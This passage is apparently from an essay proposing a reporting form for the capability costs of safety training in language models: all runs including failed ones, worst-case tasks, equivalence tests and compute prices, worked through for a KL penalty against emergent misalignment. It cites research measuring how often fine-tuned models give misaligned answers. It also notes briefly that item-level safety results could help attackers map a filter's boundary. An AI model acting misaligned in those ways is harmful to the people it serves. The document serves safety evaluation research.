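Even with these rules, a developer can run fifty tests in private, then post a dated list of the twenty on which the constraint did best. A customer or a government institute could prevent this by choosing some of the tasks after training has finished. This would also expose methods that protect only the skills a developer sampled. But outsiders would need access to the unconstrained twin, which a company may have good safety reasons not to share, so the dated list only partly solves the problem for closed models. The problem is smaller for open models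 because anyone can add a task later.

### Every run, including the failed ones

The cost table should have a column for every completed run, with the scores behind each cost. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a new and an old method of training a half-billion-parameter model that writes and corrects programs, and lists the scores for three seeds of each. On one coding score, the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one by 4.4 points. Readers can work out from the six scores that, if the two methods were equally good, all three new runs would outrank all three old ones only one time in 20.

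A researcher who trained once should say so. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), on language models that interpret time series, reports one training run per configuration and states that its confidence intervals exclude variation between runs. This disclosure requires no extra computation and keeps readers from mistaking a narrow interval for evidence about the method in general.

If a developer trained several models and released one, the table should mark which one. For *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open models, researchers repeated the supervised fine-tuning with different seeds, found that scores varied noticeably, and kept the best single run at each size. This gives users a better model, but a cost calculated from the best run alone will usually be lower than the constraint's typical cost.

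The number of failed and discarded runs belongs beside the table. Papers often omit it even when they account carefully for computing power. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the processor time behind a released model but leaves out discarded runs and retries. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) leaves out jobs that crashed or were cancelled. By contrast, *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) uses an exported log to count all 554 jobs in the project. Of these, 462 finished, and the other 92 failed or were cancelled or replaced.

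A cost report should separate unfinished runs by the reason they ended. A crash from a full disk is no evidence about a constraint, but a run that someone stopped because of bad scores may be a failure that readers need to know about.

### Worst cases and claims of "no cost"

Along with the mean, the report should give the median loss, the task with the largest loss, and the share of tasks that lost more than a stated limit. Across the twenty tasks that included Yuan's routing task, the mean loss was 2.2 points and the median was zero, although routing lost 30. The developer should set the limit before seeing any results and explain it in terms of how the model will be used.

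A developer should claim "no cost" only after an equivalence test. Verma concluded from a single seed that storing a model's weights in 4 bits did not reduce its quality, then retracted the claim after calculating how many seeds it required. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a researcher needs about 16 runs per condition to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 to detect 3 and 99 to detect 2.

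Verma accepts a single run for some quantities that barely vary, such as speed over many prompts, but not for small changes in accuracy. One run can still support a narrower claim. If the trained model passes an equivalence test over the questions, that model's loss on questions of that kind is below the limit. This helps a customer who will use that model, but it doesn't show what the constraint would do in the next training run.

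### The people affected and the answers to each question

The report should identify who depends on the tasks with the largest losses. A small research paper can do this in a sentence, such as "companies that use the model to sort incoming questions would lose most". A company with a deployed model usually has usage records, so it can estimate how much of each main user group's use goes to each task.

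Item-level results let other people regroup the questions, count those lost and gained, and find scoring errors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from a test of simple deduction. In one question, the model is given the facts that wolves fear mice and Emily is a wolf, and must answer what Emily fears. The paper grouped 1,000 of these questions by which models got them right, and the three resulting clusters closely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animal a model tended to name. An average would have hidden this, much as it hid the Greek model's changing tendency to answer "unknown".

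Releasing the answers takes some work, but the paper points out that developers have already generated them, so they don't have to run the tests again. The paper's archive holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions in one format.

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill being tested. The paper suggests keeping some questions private, releasing others after a delay and giving verified researchers early access. It also argues that open records help outsiders detect this contamination. These measures reduce the problem, but a question is no longer a reliable test once developers can train on it.

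Attackers could use some of the results. A table of safety gains by language would show where protection is weakest, and a list of the harmless biology questions that a filter blocks would help someone map the filter's boundary. A developer should therefore publish item-level results for ordinary tasks but only totals for dangerous requests, and give the details to a government institute or another trusted evaluator. This is also only a partial answer, because secrecy protects less than it seems to when attackers can find many weak points by trying prompts themselves, and outside researchers cannot check the safety figures without the details.

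Companies may also object that the table would reveal trade secrets. Readers could infer future products from task names and a company's computing budget from the number of discarded runs. A company can describe tasks in general terms and publish costs without the underlying scores, but readers then can't tell whether a large benefit came from a failed baseline run.

### One table, one plot and two levels

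The main table has one row per task. Its columns give the kind of task (expected use or stress test), the number of test items, the baseline score, the cost in each run, the mean cost, the equivalence result, and the people who depend on the task. The last rows give the summaries. A line above the table gives the constraint's strength, the safety gained, and the number of runs started, completed, and discarded. Cells without a measurement stay blank so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for a cost of zero.

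The plot has the same rows, with cost along the horizontal axis and one dot for each run. Vertical lines mark zero and the limit on either side, and the tasks appear in order of mean cost. Each run has the same color in every row, so a run that does badly on every task shows up as one color near the right-hand end of each row. Dots are better than error bars here because an error bar hides the difference between ordinary scatter and one failed run. With Yuan's data, the extraction dots would lie between −2.5 and 3.8 points, the tool-call dots between 1.9 and 6.3, and the routing dots between 16.9 and 45.0.

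A graduate student and a company with a hundred million users shouldn't have to meet the same standard, so the form has two levels.

| Part | Minimum, for papers with little computing power | Full, for deployed models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One named baseline and the safety gained at the same strength | Both baselines, and the safety gained for each main group |
| Tasks | A complete list that marks the tasks chosen beforehand | At least 20 tasks on a dated public list, including stress tests and some tasks that outsiders choose |
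| Cost table | Every score from every run, even if there was only one | Eight matched pairs of runs, with the released model marked |
| Failed runs | Number of runs started and number reported | Also the reason for discarding each run, and its scores |
| Summaries | Mean, median, worst task and share beyond the limit | Also the worst run, and new tests of the three worst tasks |
| "No cost" | No such claim about the constraint from one run | Equivalence test with a limit set beforehand |
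| People | One sentence on who depends on the worst tasks | Estimated share of use by group |
| Test items | Marked answers to ordinary questions | The same, with details of dangerous requests for trusted evaluators |

Eight pairs are a compromise. If both models vary as much as the Greek reasoning model did, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, eight pairs give a 90% interval of about ±1.9 points when the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8. With no correlation, the interval is ±4.2 points, and an equivalence test with a 5-point limit would usually fail to show equivalence even if the true cost were zero. A developer who worries about rare failures needs more constrained runs. For example, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in ten.

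The developer should fix the list of seeds in advance. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, did this and used the same seed for both models in each comparison.

### The form filled in for a KL penalty

The table below fills in the form for the KL penalty in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, at a strength of 0.1. The baseline is a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the penalty. Costs are in percentage points.

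| Task | Kind | Test items | Run 1 | Runs 2 to 8 | Equivalence test | Share of customers with such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | Expected use | 600 or 1,000 | −11.2 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| Faroese questions | Expected use | Public test set | −3.0 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| Altered arithmetic, level 1 | Stress test | 600 or 1,000 | 30.0 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
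| Altered arithmetic, level 2 | Stress test | 600 or 1,000 | 33.3 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| Altered arithmetic, level 3 | Stress test | 600 or 1,000 | 37.7 | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| Mean, expected use | | | −7.1 | (blank) | | |
| Mean, stress tests | | | 33.7 | (blank) | | |

The number of arithmetic questions is uncertain because the paper describes them as a tenth of 10,000 exercises but also describes a split that leaves about 600. It also gives two sizes for the test in the reinforcement learning experiment, 100 problems and 1,319. A required column for the number of test items would have exposed both ambiguities before publication.

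The blank run columns matter most for Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues write that the penalty consistently raised the score when they repeated the test with several seeds, but their table of repeated runs leaves out the penalty, so readers can't see how much the 3-point gain varies. The blanks matter less for the altered arithmetic, where all three levels lost at least 30 points. Filling them for five tasks with eight seeds, each with and without the penalty, would require 80 runs, of which at least 10 already exist. The researchers estimate that a typical fine-tuning run takes about 0.8 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), so the other 70 would take about 56 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for the published experiments.

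The last column is blank because university researchers have no record of what customers use fine-tuning services for. Only a company that runs such a service can fill it in. Without that column, the average cost for real customers could be anywhere between the two means.

### The rest of the form, with Yuan's study beside it

Yuan's costs for each run appear in full in an earlier table, so only the other parts of the form are needed.

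| Part | KL penalty | Yuan's DPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same fine-tuning without the penalty | Model before DPO |
| Safety gained | Misaligned answers fell from 18.8% to 1.6%, averaged over four harmful datasets | (blank) |
| Date of the task list | (blank) | June 2026, according to Yuan |
| Runs reported for each task | 1 | 8 |
| Runs failed or discarded | (blank) | 0, after 2 disclosed pilot runs |
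| Median task cost | −7.1 in expected use, 33.3 in stress tests | 3.5 |
| Worst task cost | −3.0 in expected use, 37.7 in stress tests | 30.2 |
| Tasks that lost more than 5 points | 0 of 2 in expected use, 3 of 3 stress tests | 1 of 3 |
| Worst run, averaged over tasks | (blank) | 16.5 |
| Equivalence test | (blank) | 1 of 3 tasks passed |
| People who depend on the worst task | (blank) | (blank) |
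| Material for checking answers | Code | Code, questions, scoring program and 40 saved models |

Yuan fills most of the statistical cells but leaves the safety gain blank, because the training had no safety purpose. Without a gain to compare it with, readers can't judge whether a 30-point loss in routing was worthwhile. The cell for a second baseline would also be blank, because Yuan trained no model without the extra term that keeps preferred answers likely. The release is unusually complete, though. It includes 40 saved models, covering five stages of training for each of the eight seeds, so other researchers can regenerate the answers to any question.

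The KL penalty's safety gain is large, but Kaczér and colleagues measured it on models trained on harmful answers, and measured the costs on models trained on harmless tasks. When they trained the model on good answers about the same four subjects, with no penalty, at most 1.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A customer with harmless data therefore gains very little protection from the penalty. Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise encounter someone else's misaligned model.

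The number of runs is also unclear. For the legal dataset, the paper gives two rates of misaligned answers at the same penalty strength, 2.2% and 3.0%, and describes each score as the result of a single run. Kaczér and colleagues may have trained a second model or tested the same one twice. They also mention preliminary experiments that they did not report. A count of all runs would resolve both uncertainties.

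A report on the larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model would have the opposite gap. The penalty cut misaligned answers from an average of 30.3% to 2.8%, but the paper gives no scores on harmless tasks for this version, so every cost entry would be blank.

The two studies could also miss different kinds of harm. Yuan's model already answered at least 93% of the questions in each task correctly before DPO, so those tests can detect forgetting but can't show whether the training would stop the model from learning something new. Four of the five tasks for the KL penalty began at or near zero, so they mainly detect failure to learn. A full report needs both tasks the model already does well and tasks it has yet to learn.

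### The price of repeated runs

Nobody can afford to repeat complete training runs for the largest models, which is the most common objection to repeated training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But safety training usually comes near the end of a run, and repeating only that stage costs far less.

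Eight matched pairs require 16 runs. A developer would do one of them anyway, so the pairs add 15. The table uses the same $2 price throughout, although the processors differ.

| Training to repeat | GPU-hours per run | 15 more runs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tuning, 7-billion model (Kaczér and colleagues) | 0.8 | 12 | $24 |
| Fine-tuning stage, 4-billion model (*Safety Mid-Training*) | 6 | 90 | $180 |
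| Supervised fine-tuning, 8-billion model (*Tulu 3*) | 192 | 2,880 | $5,760 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 70-billion model (*Tulu 3*) | 3,200 | 48,000 | $96,000 |
| All training, 32-billion model (Ettinger and colleagues) | 1.38 million | 20.6 million | $41 million |

The second row comes from *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which trained small models in several stages on a workstation with four processors. One fine-tuning run took about an hour and a half, while the whole project took about 15 days.

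A developer whose 70-billion-parameter model gets its safety examples during supervised fine-tuning would need 48,000 GPU-hours for the 15 extra runs. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, testing took about 29% of the combined time for training and testing. At that rate, the total with testing would be about 68,000 GPU-hours, or $135,000. That is 5% of what Ettinger and colleagues spent on training a model less than half the size, so it would probably be a smaller share of this developer's own budget. A company that sells access to such a model can afford this.

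The estimate assumes that the developer measures the cost immediately after the safety stage. If preference training and reinforcement learning follow, the cost may change, and a developer who wants the final cost has to repeat those stages too. For the 32-billion model, all the training after pretraining took about nine days on the full cluster, or 221,000 GPU-hours. Fifteen repeats would use more than twice as much GPU time as the original training. The true total would be lower, because the 221,000 GPU-hours include repeated runs of each stage, which Ettinger and colleagues used to choose settings. Repeating one stage also can't show whether the pretraining run was unlucky.

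A developer can instead spend most of the runs on smaller models. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* used seven seeds for one comparison at 101 million parameters, two at 354 million and one at 1.2 billion. Small models can show that a training method often fails, but they are a poor guide to its cost in large models. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, so a cost measured on a small model could have the wrong sign.

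If neither option is practical, the report can state that there was one run and leave the other columns blank. A tight budget doesn't always rule out repeat runs, though. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, each run at 1.2 billion parameters took only about 2.8 GPU-hours. Yuan, an independent researcher without outside funding, completed all eight runs within the GPU quota of Kaggle, a data-science website.

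### A worst case in the headlines

Opponents of safety measures could quote the largest number in the table and ignore the rest. "Safety penalty stops AI from learning algebra" would be fair for three rows of the KL penalty form but false for the row on ordinary arithmetic. A company that wanted to weaken an expensive filter could likewise quote only the refusal rate for enzyme designers.

The layout helps a little, because readers can see that the three worst rows are stress tests, that on both ordinary tasks the model did better with the penalty, and that misaligned answers fell by more than 17 points. A company that knew how many customers had such tasks could add that the largest losses affected, for example, one customer in 200. But no format can prevent a headline writer from leaving all of this out.

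The form also makes costs look more certain than benefits. A loss on a translation test is easy to measure, but the main benefit of a biology filter may be preventing a disaster, which is much harder to measure. A table with eight precise columns of costs beside a single uncertain safety figure could persuade readers that the constraint isn't worth having, even when it is. The developer should therefore state in words what the constraint is meant to prevent and how uncertain the safety figure is. This only partly fixes the problem, because readers tend to give more weight to numbers.

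Leaving out the worst task would be a poor solution, because customers who rely on it would notice the 30-point drop when they used the model and would then have reason to doubt the developer's safety figures too. Publishing the row also gives the developer a chance to fix the drop without weakening the protection for everyone else, for example by exempting a harmless task from the penalty or training the model on more examples of it.
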